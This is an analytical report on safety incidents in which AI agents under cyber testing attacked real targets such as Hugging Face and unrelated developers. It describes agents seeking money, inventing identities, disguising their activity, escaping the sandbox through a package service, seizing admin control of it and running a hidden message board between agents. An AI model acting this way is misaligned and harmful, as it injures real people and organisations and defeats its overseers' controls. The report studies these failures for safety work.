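Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and nine of the ten runs. Those nine runs were 21% of its 43, compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would take such actions elsewhere. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left, so the runs were not independent even though AISI had started them separately.

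Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. But agents in other runs went beyond those limits even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches. AISI can't yet determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

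### Which actions were instrumental

An agent can take an unintended instrumental action even if it believes it is in a simulation, because the definition doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the target. Those beliefs matter more for choosing a remedy. If a false belief caused the action, accurate information may prevent a repeat, but an agent that already knows the facts needs a different incentive or a stronger barrier.

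| Action | Agent's apparent belief | Unintended instrumental action? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | The target was real and out of scope | Yes |
| Risking its own task to help others | Often that its own chance was already gone | Only if the agent's goal included helping others |
| Attacking a company with the target's name | The company was the target | At first a mistake about the target, later unclear |
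| Seeking money for a phone number | This was a simulation | Yes |
| Attacking a company found by scanning | This was a simulation | Mainly a mistake about the target |
| Inventing identities to get code accepted | Unclear | Yes |

Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong company was not an instrumental action at first, because its testers had asked it to break into the target. After it identified the company as real, it may have continued because it misread its permission, as its reasoning in two of the runs suggests, or because it was pursuing the flag regardless of what it was permitted to do. A tester could help settle this by repeating the run with an added instruction that real companies are out of bounds. If the model then stopped, a misread permission would be the better explanation.

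The search for money is a small and fairly pure example of what Bostrom predicted. The task did not call for money, and the model sought it only because it could lead, in four steps, to something useful. Two-thirds of the July agents sampled in the table of motives sought infrastructure or credentials that might be useful. This is some support for instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks went after the same resources. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, they were trying to fool the same scorer, and they read one another's messages.

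AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and hadn't told them to leave people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. An agent might have taken this as permission, but then it is hard to see why it would disguise its earlier activity when challenged, unless it believed that the disguise was also part of the test.

### What people had foreseen

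Researchers had long expected this general kind of behaviour. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that capable agents would seek resources, and Hibbard worried in 2012 that an agent under test might try to bribe its testers. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade before the attack. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR also found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

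Designers had also anticipated some of the risks. OpenAI's controls were meant to stop agents from making unauthorised outside connections, and ExploitGym's creators knew that some of their tasks might be impossible. But the package service, which OpenAI had set up partly to reduce direct access to the internet, became both a way out of the test environment and a side channel between the agents. This was a failure of what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Wijk and colleagues understand that the service's makers hadn't designed it to keep users' activity separate.

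AISI says it "did not anticipate" the severity of its agents' behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and that this way of assessing threats now has to change. All these accounts date from after the incidents, so they are weaker evidence of what staff expected than earlier documents would be.

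The evidence is better for OpenAI, because its agents had already done much of this. On 8 May, an agent in training couldn't open the files its task required and tried to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. By the end of May, agents had an active message board and had reached the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this.

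On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a group of ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was.

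Perhaps nobody predicted the message board before May, but OpenAI knew about it by July. The company blocked the known paths, wiped the old messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents still had impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared service, and within a day they were leaving messages for one another by a different method.
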